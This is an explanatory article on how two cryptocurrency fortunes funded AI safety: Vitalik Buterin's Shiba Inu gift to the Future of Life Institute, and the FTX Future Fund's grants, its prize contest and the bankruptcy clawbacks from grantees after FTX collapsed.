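# Crypto fortunes as funders of AI safety: the FTX Future Fund and Vitalik Buterin's gift

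## AI safety's funders before 2021 and the Shiba Inu gift

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Until 2021 it was a small field funded largely by a handful of people who had grown rich in technology. It then received money from two cryptocurrency fortunes. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, which sold it for roughly half a billion dollars. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, started a grant-making fund that collapsed with the exchange later that year.

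An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many people in AI safety think that advanced AI poses one. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Fortune (2025) credits its founding to two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. If the future could hold a vast number of lives, slightly reducing the chance of losing it may be worth more than a lot of good done today. This reasoning led a movement about effective charity to fund work on AI, though people can worry about AI without accepting any of these views.

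### Who paid before 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. A year later Elon Musk gave it $10 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The money seeded a grant programme that FLI describes on its *Finances* page as the world's first academic one in AI safety. The gift was large for both the field and FLI at the time, but it doesn't appear as a single sum in FLI's Form 990s, the public financial returns that US nonprofits file each year with the tax authority. The returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* listing show contributions of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, so Musk presumably paid in instalments or sent part of the money by another route.

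Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a steadier source. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started it as their foundation. It lists small general-support grants to FLI of $100,000 for 2017, $250,000 for 2018, $100,000 for 2019 and $176,000 for 2020. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, puts the foundation's total support for FLI at $1.9 million and lists a further $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

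Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, gave more widely. In *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) judged that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor. Tallinn co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and gave to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. He was also an early backer of OpenAI.

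Tallinn was also giving cryptocurrency to AI safety before either of the two big fortunes came along. He told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. To support safety research at Faculty, a London AI company, he sent it 350 units of ether (Ethereum's currency) in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $750,000 together on the days he gave them. Had he sold the coins first, he would have owed capital gains tax and had less to give. Faculty's accountants had to find somebody who knew how to book the gift. They settled on treating the coins as an intangible asset, so a fall in price would count as a loss but a rise would not appear in the accounts. Faculty sold about $144,000 of the ether within a year or so and kept most of the rest. Bitcoin and ether trade in markets large enough to absorb sales of a few hundred thousand dollars easily, but Buterin's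 gift was harder to sell.

At the end of 2020 FLI had net assets of $2,360,211. It had taken in $481,825 in contributions that year, spent slightly less, and paid no salaries. Donors had given it about $13.5 million in total since 2014.

### A gift nobody had asked for

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price rests mainly on popularity. Someone using the alias Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and sent half of the tokens to Buterin. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, quote the reason given in the coin's founding document: "There is no greatness without vulnerability." Buterin could wreck the coin by selling his tokens, but Ryoshi argued that it would grow as long as he didn't. The arrangement also took half the supply off the market and attached Buterin's famous name to the coin without his consent.

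Rekt's *FOMO on Meme Street II*, an anonymous account from a site that follows crypto mishaps, reports that Shiba Inu's creators put 49.5% of the tokens into a trading pool on Uniswap and sent the other 50.5% to Buterin. Uniswap is an exchange where people trade against a shared reserve of assets. The total supply was one quadrillion, so Buterin held about 505 trillion tokens.

For months the tokens were worth little. Then demand surged in the spring of 2021, and by Rekt's estimate the price rose about 28,000% in thirty days. It peaked at $0.00003791 on 10 May, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). The paper value of Buterin's holding, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price, passed $1 billion during the rise and comes to about $19 billion at the peak price.

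Buterin could not access the wallet straight away because its keys were in cold storage, away from any device on the internet, and he had to recover them first. He began making transactions on 12 May. The creators had also sent him claims on a share of the Uniswap pool, and he cashed these in. He had difficulty selling some of the meme coins for ether. Rekt counted four failed Shiba Inu transactions, although Buterin had offered very high fees. For another coin, Dogelon Mars, he used a service that sends a trade directly to the miners who process it, which hides it from bots that watch for large orders.

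Buterin then gave ether to several charities. The largest of these gifts was 13,292 ether, about $50 million at that day's price, to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the same week he gave MIRI 1,050 ether (close to $4 million), which it could sell in an afternoon. He also gave 1,000 ether and a large amount of Dogelon Mars to the Methuselah Foundation, which works against ageing, 500 ether to the Charter Cities Institute, and Akita Inu tokens to Gitcoin, which funds open-source software.

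Buterin sent 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens and 500 ether to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund, or CryptoRelief, which the crypto entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had set up a few weeks before. The gift was worth about $1.2 billion on paper. Until then, CryptoRelief had handed out $1.4 million worth of supplies. Rekt says Buterin sold these tokens and donated the proceeds, but that cannot be right, because the fund's spokesperson told McGregor and colleagues the next day that the fund did not know how much the coins would sell for.

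Shiba Inu's price fell 33% on the news, cutting the coin's total market value by nearly $4 billion to $7.6 billion. Akita Inu dropped 44% and Dogelon Mars 57%. Buterin's gift was surely the main cause, but not the only one. Ether lost 10% over the same day, and Rekt mentions a tweet from Musk about Tesla and bitcoin that had shaken the whole market. Most of the losses came before CryptoRelief had sold much. Holders had priced the coin as if Buterin's half of the supply would never be sold, and now a tenth of that half was held by people whose job was to sell it.

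Four days later, late on Sunday 16 May, Buterin "burned" more than 410 trillion of his remaining tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. CoinDesk put their paper value at $6.7 billion. In a note attached to a transaction, he explained that this was 90% of what he had left, and that the last 10% would go to a charity, not yet chosen, with values like CryptoRelief's but "a more long-term orientation". He wrote of the position the coin's makers had put him in: "I don't *want* to be a locus of power of that kind." The price hardly moved, because traders had already assumed the tokens were out of circulation.

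Buterin did not name FLI in his note, but the dates and amounts closely match its gift. A tenth of the remainder is about 46 trillion tokens, which had a paper value of some $730 million at the $0.000016 that CoinDesk quoted on 17 May. FLI booked its gift at $666 million. Buterin gave 50 trillion tokens to CryptoRelief and about 46 trillion to FLI, and had destroyed more than four times as many as he gave away. People often say he split his Shiba Inu between the two organisations, which is nearly true if the destroyed tokens are left out.

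### Why $600 million of tokens might fetch $46 million

Kris Marszalek, who runs the exchange Crypto.com, immediately warned that CryptoRelief's "real dollar amount is likely much lower" than the headline figure. He was referring to market depth, the amount of an asset that can be sold before the selling sharply lowers its price. A token's latest price comes from the last small trade, and no buyers had committed to paying that price for 50 trillion more tokens.

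The effect is easy to calculate for a Uniswap-style pool, which holds reserves of two assets, here ether and tokens, and sets prices by keeping the product of the two reserves constant after each trade. In a hypothetical pool with $50 million of ether and $50 million of tokens, no fees, and a constant dollar price for ether, someone sells tokens quoted at another $50 million. The number of tokens in the pool doubles, so the amount of ether must halve. The seller receives $25 million of ether, and the token's price falls to a quarter of what it was because the pool now holds half as much ether and twice as many tokens.

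In general, if the pool holds R dollars of ether and the seller brings tokens quoted at S dollars, the seller receives

R × S / (R + S)

and the price falls to (R / (R + S))² of its starting level. For a small sale the loss is trivial: tokens quoted at $500,000 bring about $495,000. For tokens quoted at $600 million the formula gives 50 × 600 / 650, or about $46 million, and leaves the price at 1/169 of where it began. However many tokens the seller brings, the pool can never pay out more than the $50 million of ether it contains.

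So when a holder has far more tokens than the market can take, the proceeds depend on how much money buyers have ready, and the paper value is almost useless for predicting them. Buterin has recalled that he expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for its tokens. On this arithmetic that was a sensible guess, since an immediate sale would have raised roughly that much if buyers had no more than that to spend.

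The guess was too low by a factor of twenty or more, and the same formula helps explain why. Splitting a sale into lots raises much more money if new buyers arrive between lots, but nothing extra if the lots are sold back to back, because each lot lowers the price for the next. Suppose the seller offers the $600 million in sixty lots of $10 million, and waits after each lot until other people have bought the tokens back out of the pool and restored the old price. Each lot then brings in $8.3 million, for a total of $500 million, though the pool never contains more than $50 million of ether.

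Real markets are more complicated than this. Binance and Huobi, both large exchanges, had just listed Shiba Inu, so sellers were no longer confined to a single pool. Marszalek therefore advised CryptoRelief to sell slowly. But however slowly a charity sells, turning a meme coin into hundreds of millions of dollars requires buyers who will take on the coin's risk. The money that reached the charities came from people who wanted Shiba Inu coins, many of them small investors. CryptoRelief was uneasy about this, and one of its members, Punit Agarwal, wrote that the fund was looking for ways to use the tokens "without harming retail investors".

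### What FLI received

Four figures for the gift are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $665.8 million | FLI's own valuation, on its 2021 Form 990 | Value of noncash gifts on receipt |
| €603 million | FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions | The gift as a declared source of funding, in euros |
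| $549.5 million | FLI's 2021 Form 990 | Total revenue for the year, after losses on sales |
| About $500 million | Buterin's recollection | Cash that FLI got for the tokens |

The two dollar figures from the tax return are consistent, according to the individual lines on Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofit filings. FLI reported $665,882,523 in noncash gifts, nearly all of which must be Buterin's tokens, and about $4.6 million in cash gifts, for total contributions of $670.5 million. Adding $2.6 million of investment income and subtracting a $123.6 million loss on the sale of assets gives revenue of $549,531,672. That figure doesn't exactly match either the value of Buterin's gift or the proceeds from it, but it is closer to the proceeds.

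The euro figure matches $665.9 million at a rate of $1.10 per euro, but the rate in May 2021 was about $1.21. FLI may have converted at a later rate or started from a different dollar amount.

Buterin's $500 million is a round number from memory, but it falls between two rough estimates based on FLI's tax return. FLI booked the noncash gifts at $665.9 million and reported a $123.6 million loss, so it would have received about $542 million if it had sold every token by December 2021. However, its year-end balance sheet lists $123.9 million under "other assets", which could well include unsold cryptocurrency. If that whole amount was unsold cryptocurrency, sales had brought in about $418 million by then. Both estimates assume that the loss came from selling the tokens, not from something FLI bought with the proceeds.

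There is no public record of how FLI sold the tokens. The return gives only totals for the year, without dates, buyers or the name of a broker or trading firm. FLI had four employees at the time, so it very likely had outside help. It paid about $1.5 million for unspecified professional services, but nothing connects that payment to the tokens. The loss suggests that FLI sold, on average, well below the price at which it had booked the gift. It did not hold what remained for long, and reported only $28,400 in digital assets at the end of 2022.

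MEXC's *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*, a repost on a crypto exchange's news page, denies that FLI made such a sale. It calls the $500 million claim inaccurate and attributes the big sale to CryptoRelief, which realised about $463.9 million through Wintermute, a trading firm. The CryptoRelief figure comes from the crypto news outlet DL News and may well be correct, but the denial is wrong. FLI began 2021 with $2.4 million and ended it with $413 million in cash, savings and securities, and apart from the tokens it had received only a few million dollars. There were two large sales, one by FLI and one by CryptoRelief, of similar blocks of the same coin.

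CryptoRelief and FLI got similar prices for their Shiba Inu tokens, about $9 and $11 per million respectively, if FLI had 46 trillion to sell. CryptoRelief's $463.9 million is less than 40% of its $1.2 billion headline valuation, while FLI's $500 million would be three-quarters of its own. That gap is due more to the valuation dates than to skill in selling, because CryptoRelief's valuation used a price from before the crash and FLI's used one from after it.

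FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional, and its 2021 tax return lists all $537 million of its net assets as free of donor restrictions. Buterin criticised how FLI had used the money in 2026, but he had kept no legal say over it. The contributions FLI recorded in 2021 were about fifty times the total it had received in the previous seven years.

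## The FTX Future Fund's grants in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried planned to give his fortune away gradually and paid a staff to choose the recipients, whereas Buterin gave his tokens away within days and let the charities decide how to spend them.

At 20, Bankman-Fried set out to "earn to give", which in effective altruism means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. He worked as a trader, started a crypto trading firm called Alameda Research, and in 2019 co-founded FTX, an exchange where customers could swap cryptocurrency for dollars and other assets. FTX was supposed to earn fees on its customers' trades, and Alameda to profit from its own trades. At its height, FTX was valued at $32 billion. Bankman-Fried was at one point worth more than $22 billion, according to an estimate cited by Fortune (2022), and he had committed to giving all of it away.

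Much of Sam Bankman-Fried's giving went through the FTX Foundation, to which his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed. The foundation's Future Fund supported longtermist projects and made advanced AI one of its top priorities. Its concerns were that people could lose control of AI systems and that whoever had the best systems could gain enormous power over everyone else.

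The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. It said in its launch post that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion. It did not disclose an endowment, as the American Bankruptcy Institute notes, so as far as outsiders could tell, its grants depended on continued contributions from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues.

Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. He started with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, and Avital Balwit joined by June. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen calls Aschenbrenner "a driving force" behind the project. Four people could not easily investigate enough projects to spend even the lower sum, so they looked for ways to have others find them.

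### Three ways to spend the money

The first was regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them recommend grants. *The Future Fund's regranting program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first group of 21 people. By early April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Regrantors recommended promising projects to staff, who checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours, and approved it unless they found a problem. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed the same projects.

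The second was an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund accepted 69, or 4%. First reviewers scored a fifth of the applications at 6 out of 10 or higher, and 18% of those were funded. That makes about 61 grants, so very few applications with lower scores received money.

Staff also made grants that they had found themselves. They had made only 25 by the end of June, but these came to $73 million, or 55% of the total across all three channels, although the fund described its approach as highly decentralised. The largest included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a longtermist grantmaker; about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism; and a $10 million investment in a company developing a Covid vaccine.

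In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) were most pleased with regranting. Most of the projects found this way were new to them, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. They had hoped that the open call would attract startup founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the good applications came from people already in the movement or in the fund's fields. They estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. A reader, Dominik Peters, asked whether that figure counted the hours regrantors put in. Another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, pointed out that an open call also takes more of the applicants' time, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

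### What AI safety received

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them (29%) but only $20 million of the money (15%).

| Channel | All grants | Total value | AI grants | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
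| Whole fund | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The AI sums by channel add up to $21 million because of rounding. Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, and staff put in about 7% of theirs. The fund gave less to AI than to either effective altruism ($34 million) or preventing pandemics and recovering from catastrophes ($30 million). But the AI category is narrow, and some of the money for effective altruism helped AI safety indirectly. For example, staff gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where a lot of AI safety research first appears.

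The largest AI regrant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer, because they may be unable to judge the answers of very capable systems. Through the open call, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, got $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The ML Safety Scholars Program got up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students about machine learning and its safety problems for nine weeks over the summer. A $50,000 regrant paid for prizes in a contest to detect "trojans", hidden flaws that make a neural network suddenly change its behaviour under certain conditions.

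Many AI grants were much smaller. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of safety research, and more than 20 students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly on AI safety. Excluding Ought's $5 million, the average AI regrant was about $100,000.

Later counts of the fund's AI spending are higher. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, puts it at $30 million. It also says that FTX and its associates gave or promised more than $530 million to AI organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in the AI company Anthropic.

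Timing explains some of the difference between $20 million and $30 million. The fund kept making grants after June, and Fortune (2022) puts its total pledges at $160 million. If AI had received the same 15% share of the extra $28 million, it would have gained only about $4 million. The fund also did not publish every grant. Its public list in July had no staff-chosen AI grant of $5 million, although the June figures include one. The list also omitted the $1.25 million that the Alignment Research Center received and the $6.5 million that Nover, in *Hard Numbers*, reports for the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Adding the last two amounts would bring the June figure to almost $28 million, unless it already included some of that money. The remaining gap is small enough that classification could explain it, since someone counting by hand has to decide whether a forecasting project or a student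 fellowship is about AI.

### A prize for changing the fund's mind

On 23 September the fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could show that it was badly wrong about AI. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that their spending rested on difficult judgements that too few people had examined. They thought it possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that they should be spending even more on it.

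The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can do, for $25 an hour or less, any job a person can do. Entrants had to change one of Beckstead's own three probabilities, which he described as fair betting odds.

| Proposition | Fund's position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
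| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

An analysis that moved the fund to one of these thresholds would win $500,000. Moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for the best new reference work or critique on a question, and at least six smaller awards.

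The first probability is conditional, so it is not the fund's estimate of the overall danger. Beckstead described his forecast for AGI as a curve that starts high and falls steadily to half its height by 2100. If the total probability under that curve is 60%, the chance of AGI by 2070 is about 41%. Multiplying that by 15% gives an overall risk of roughly 6%. At the prize thresholds, the risk would be about 3% or 15%. Even 3% is a large chance of losing everything, so a winning sceptic might not have persuaded a longtermist funder to abandon AI, but could still have changed how the fund divided its money between AI and other causes such as pandemics.

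The fund judged the contest itself and admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would recognise a mistake. So it planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events), that could award prizes the fund had refused. Their records covered only short-term questions, and the fund wanted them mainly as an impartial jury.

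Nobody won the contest, because FTX failed six weeks before the deadline. Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, and one of the first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in AGI within 30 years.

### The arguments before the collapse

The fund kept the names of its regrantors private. In a comment on the June update, a reader called quinn asked for a list so that people could contact the regrantors interested in their field. Jeff Kaufman replied that requests would overwhelm the regrantors, and that the program was meant to use what they already knew. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game, because the backers of a bad project could go down the list until one regrantor said yes.

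Another commenter, Gavin, worried that publicity would leave regrantors wondering whether every new acquaintance was after their budget. A former grantmaker had told him they quit partly because of flattery. Gavin accepted that secrecy could lead to nepotism and weak accountability, but considered those risks smaller. He also noted that the open call had until then balanced the private channel, and the fund had just said it had no plans for another soon. Anyone who didn't know a regrantor would have had a hard time getting the fund's attention. Gavin suggested that regrantors could anonymously post what they were looking for, with a form attached, which would have met most of the objections on both sides.

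For the grants it published, the fund named the recipient and the purpose but not the regrantor, so the public did not know who was directing much of this money. Outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest and had to trust the staff's screening. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

The amount of money also bothered people. In April, Rosenfeld warned in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) that effective altruists' spending often looked wasteful and self-serving, and that financial incentives could distort their thinking. For example, someone whose salary depends on a funder's belief that AI is dangerous has a reason not to question that belief. Rosenfeld still thought the spending was probably very good overall. In *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not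 optics or epistemics* (2022), Ben Kuhn argued that the greater danger was grift, since easy money attracts people who don't share the movement's values. One reader replied that grift would damage thinking too, because grifters gain from making it hard to tell who is doing real work. As a result, the reader said, a group where half the members are grifters might get almost nothing done.

Grants from the open call were hard to get, with only 4% of applications accepted. The fund also paid for some of the criticism, through a $100,000 regrant for a contest for critiques of effective altruism. Some regrantors said that having a budget had improved their motives. One felt "much less complacent" and had started asking how to make good projects happen. But the fund chose these quotations, and it was paying regrantors partly according to how much they gave out. The critics also had little more than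 anecdotes, and a few months of grants was too short a record to show who was right.

Some readers also worried about the fund's speed. When it launched, one commenter feared that a small team judging brief proposals quickly would favour famous people and well-known institutions. Another reader, Locke_USA, later argued that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to develop an idea, which may be why so few of them made strong applications. But a quick decision sometimes made a grant possible. A regrantor who had read a law student's paper on biological weapons recommended paying him to work on biosecurity, and the fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before he had to answer a law firm's job offer.

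The fund judged that few of its grants looked wasteful, and that it would probably have made about 80% of the regrants by value even without deferring to the regrantors. It called this early evidence and planned a fuller review in the autumn. Parker Whitfill proposed the much better test of waiting a few years and then comparing projects that had narrowly won funding with those that had narrowly missed it. FTX collapsed before anyone could do this.

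Meanwhile, some universities were trying to vet the fund. The University of California, Irvine, commented on the launch post that it could not confirm the FTX Foundation was a US charity, as state tax law and its own policy required. UC Santa Cruz asked for basic details about the foundation in order to register it as a sponsor, and other readers voted the request down.

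## FTX's bankruptcy and the claims on money already given

The fund's real problem was that Bankman-Fried was spending money that belonged to FTX's customers. Checking whether the FTX Foundation was a registered charity would not have uncovered this. Customers thought the exchange was holding their deposits, but billions of dollars had gone to Alameda, his trading firm, and from there into investments, property and political donations. The judge who sentenced him put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

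FTX collapsed in less than two weeks. In early November 2022 CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet relied heavily on FTT, a token FTX had issued. Like FLI's Shiba Inu, FTT was hard to sell in bulk without sharply lowering its price. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX could not pay them all. The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, as Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. In their resignation letter, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

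A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week that he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

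### Unpaid, unspent and spent grants

The fund's grantees included at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and its grants to university-linked projects totaled more than $13 million, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Some grantees had been promised money but had not received it. A promised gift is hard to enforce in court, and even an enforceable promise would only have made a researcher a creditor alongside customers who had lost their savings.

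Other grantees had received their money and still held most of it, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests. A third group had already spent the money on salaries, rent and research. Many people fell somewhere in between. *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, describes the blogger's own $33,000, received in the summer of 2022, about a fifth of which was left when the theft came to light.

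Anyone who had received money now had to worry about the FTX estate, meaning the bankrupt companies under new managers whose job was to recover as much as possible for creditors.

### How a clawback works

Bankruptcy is supposed to divide what a failed company has left fairly among the people it owes. That would not work if the company could pay its favourite creditors, or give its assets away, shortly before filing. The US Bankruptcy Code therefore gives an estate three main ways to take back, or "claw back", some earlier payments.

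| Route | What the estate can recover | How far back | Earliest date for FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (section 547) | Payments of existing debts that gave one creditor more than its share | 90 days, or a year for insiders | 13 August 2022 |
| Fraudulent transfer (section 548) | Transfers meant to cheat creditors, or made by an insolvent company for too little in return | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
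| State law (through section 544) | Largely the same transfers as section 548 | Usually four years | 11 November 2018 |

The 90-day rule matters less for grants because it covers payments of debts, such as an overdue bill, and most grants are gifts. It could apply to an instalment that FTX already owed under a binding grant agreement.

Section 548 is the main danger to a charity. It lets the estate recover a "fraudulent transfer" even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate must show either that the company made the payment with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors or that, regardless of intent, the company was insolvent and did not get "reasonably equivalent value" in return. FTX got nothing of commercial value for a research grant, so the argument on the second test would mostly be about whether it was insolvent at the time.

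Section 548 protects a recipient who took money in good faith, but only up to the value it gave in exchange. Suppose FTX had paid a caterer $10,000 for food worth $10,000 and given another $10,000 to a charity, and neither knew of the fraud. The caterer could keep its money, but the charity would not have this protection because it gave FTX no value. Even if it did everything it promised with the grant, the benefit went to the public and left FTX with nothing that creditors could share.

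Congress softened this rule for charities in 1998, after trustees had pursued churches for the donations of bankrupt members. The exception generally protects gifts of up to 15% of a donor's annual income, but only if the donor is an individual and did not intend to defraud creditors. The FTX companies were not individuals, and Bankman-Fried's conviction made it hard for grantees to argue that there was no intent to defraud.

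State law lets the estate go back further, usually four years. If the company intended fraud, many states also allow a claim within a year of when someone could reasonably have discovered the transfer. An estate can also pursue anyone who received the money from the first recipient, unless they gave value for it in good faith and did not know the transfer could be reversed. A researcher who had earned a salary from an FTX grantee could keep it.

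A bankruptcy estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so FTX's estate had until November 2024. A grantee that had heard nothing by then was probably safe, unless it had agreed to extend the deadline.

### Effective Ventures repays everything from 2022

The largest known repayment by a grantee came from Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in the US and UK that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and other projects. In late 2023 the charities announced that they had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The US charity paid $22.54 million and the UK charity $4,246,503.

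All of the 2022 payments fell within the two-year limit, Effective Ventures had given FTX nothing of equal value for them, and its good faith would not have helped. The US charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate did not recover. One commenter on a post about the settlement, written by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thought the charity would probably have won a case about the 2018 money, because it arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy and the estate would have struggled to show that Alameda was already insolvent. The 2019 payments were very small. The commenter guessed that the charity agreed to repay the 2022 money in full partly so that the estate would drop these older claims, though it may also have wanted to avoid the publicity of a court fight.

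Much of the US charity's money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, with $2.5 million for the Atlas fellowship. Effective Ventures assured other donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. It paid with money that had come from FTX and money from a donor who knew what it was for, so a funder that had no part in FTX bore some of the cost of the collapse. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy.

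In the filing that asked the judge to approve the settlement, the estate said that suing many of the people who had received smaller grants through the charity would cost more than it was worth. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to the students who had received a few thousand dollars each for a summer project.

### The claims on AI safety groups

Without waiting for a demand, ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would set aside its $1.25 million grant until it could find a responsible way to return it. In 2024 it reported that it had paid the money to the estate, minus legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also returned all of its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. Outside AI safety, Stanford University said it would give back all of its FTX gifts. The estate put these gifts at about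 $5.5 million in a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2023).

In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to get information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had paid the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and about any contracts behind the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Such a subpoena helps an estate decide whether it has a claim, but is not a demand for the money. It is unclear whether the estate later demanded it.

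The dispute with Lightcone was more bitter. Lightcone was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, which received money on its behalf. Habryka says FTX gave Lightcone about $4 million, and that by the time of the bankruptcy Lightcone had spent almost all of it on the forums it runs, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and on an office for researchers. He offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of Lightcone's cash and other assets. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and filed a complaint, which Habryka said they would fight.

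The complaint also sought $1 million that FTX had put down as a deposit for a property purchase. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned this money. The purchase closed on 4 November 2022, and the deposit was due to go back to FTX just as the company collapsed. The title company tried to contact the payer, North Dimension, and got no answer. North Dimension was an Alameda company whose bank account had received FTX customers' deposits, so the link between customers' money and an AI safety group was unusually direct.

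Habryka admitted that he had ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023. Every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, but he came to think this advice was a mistake. The estate had demanded about $5 million, a large sum for an organisation of Lightcone's size. Lightcone Infrastructure's late-2024 fundraiser, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, aimed to raise about $3 million to cover the next twelve months.

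### The Anthropic shares

FTX's biggest payment to an AI organisation was its roughly $500 million investment in Anthropic, which makes Claude. The estate did not need to claw this money back, because FTX had received shares that the estate could sell.

In February 2024 a judge approved the sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic, then about 8% of the company. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* put the expected proceeds at more than $1 billion. The stake was worth $1.2 billion at one valuation then circulating, $15 billion, and $1.44 billion at the other, $18 billion. The estate sold the shares in stages that year for about $1.3 billion, according to its court filings. The profit of some $800 million was about five times what the Future Fund had pledged in total. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, says the investment substantially helped to repay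 FTX's customers.

In his appeal, Bankman-Fried pointed to successes like this one and argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court answered that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he was sure he could return it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

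By early 2024 the estate's lawyers expected creditors to be "paid in full". They meant that creditors would get the dollar value of each account on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, when crypto prices were very low. A customer who had owned one bitcoin got its November 2022 price plus interest, and missed the later rise in price.

### Replacing the lost grants

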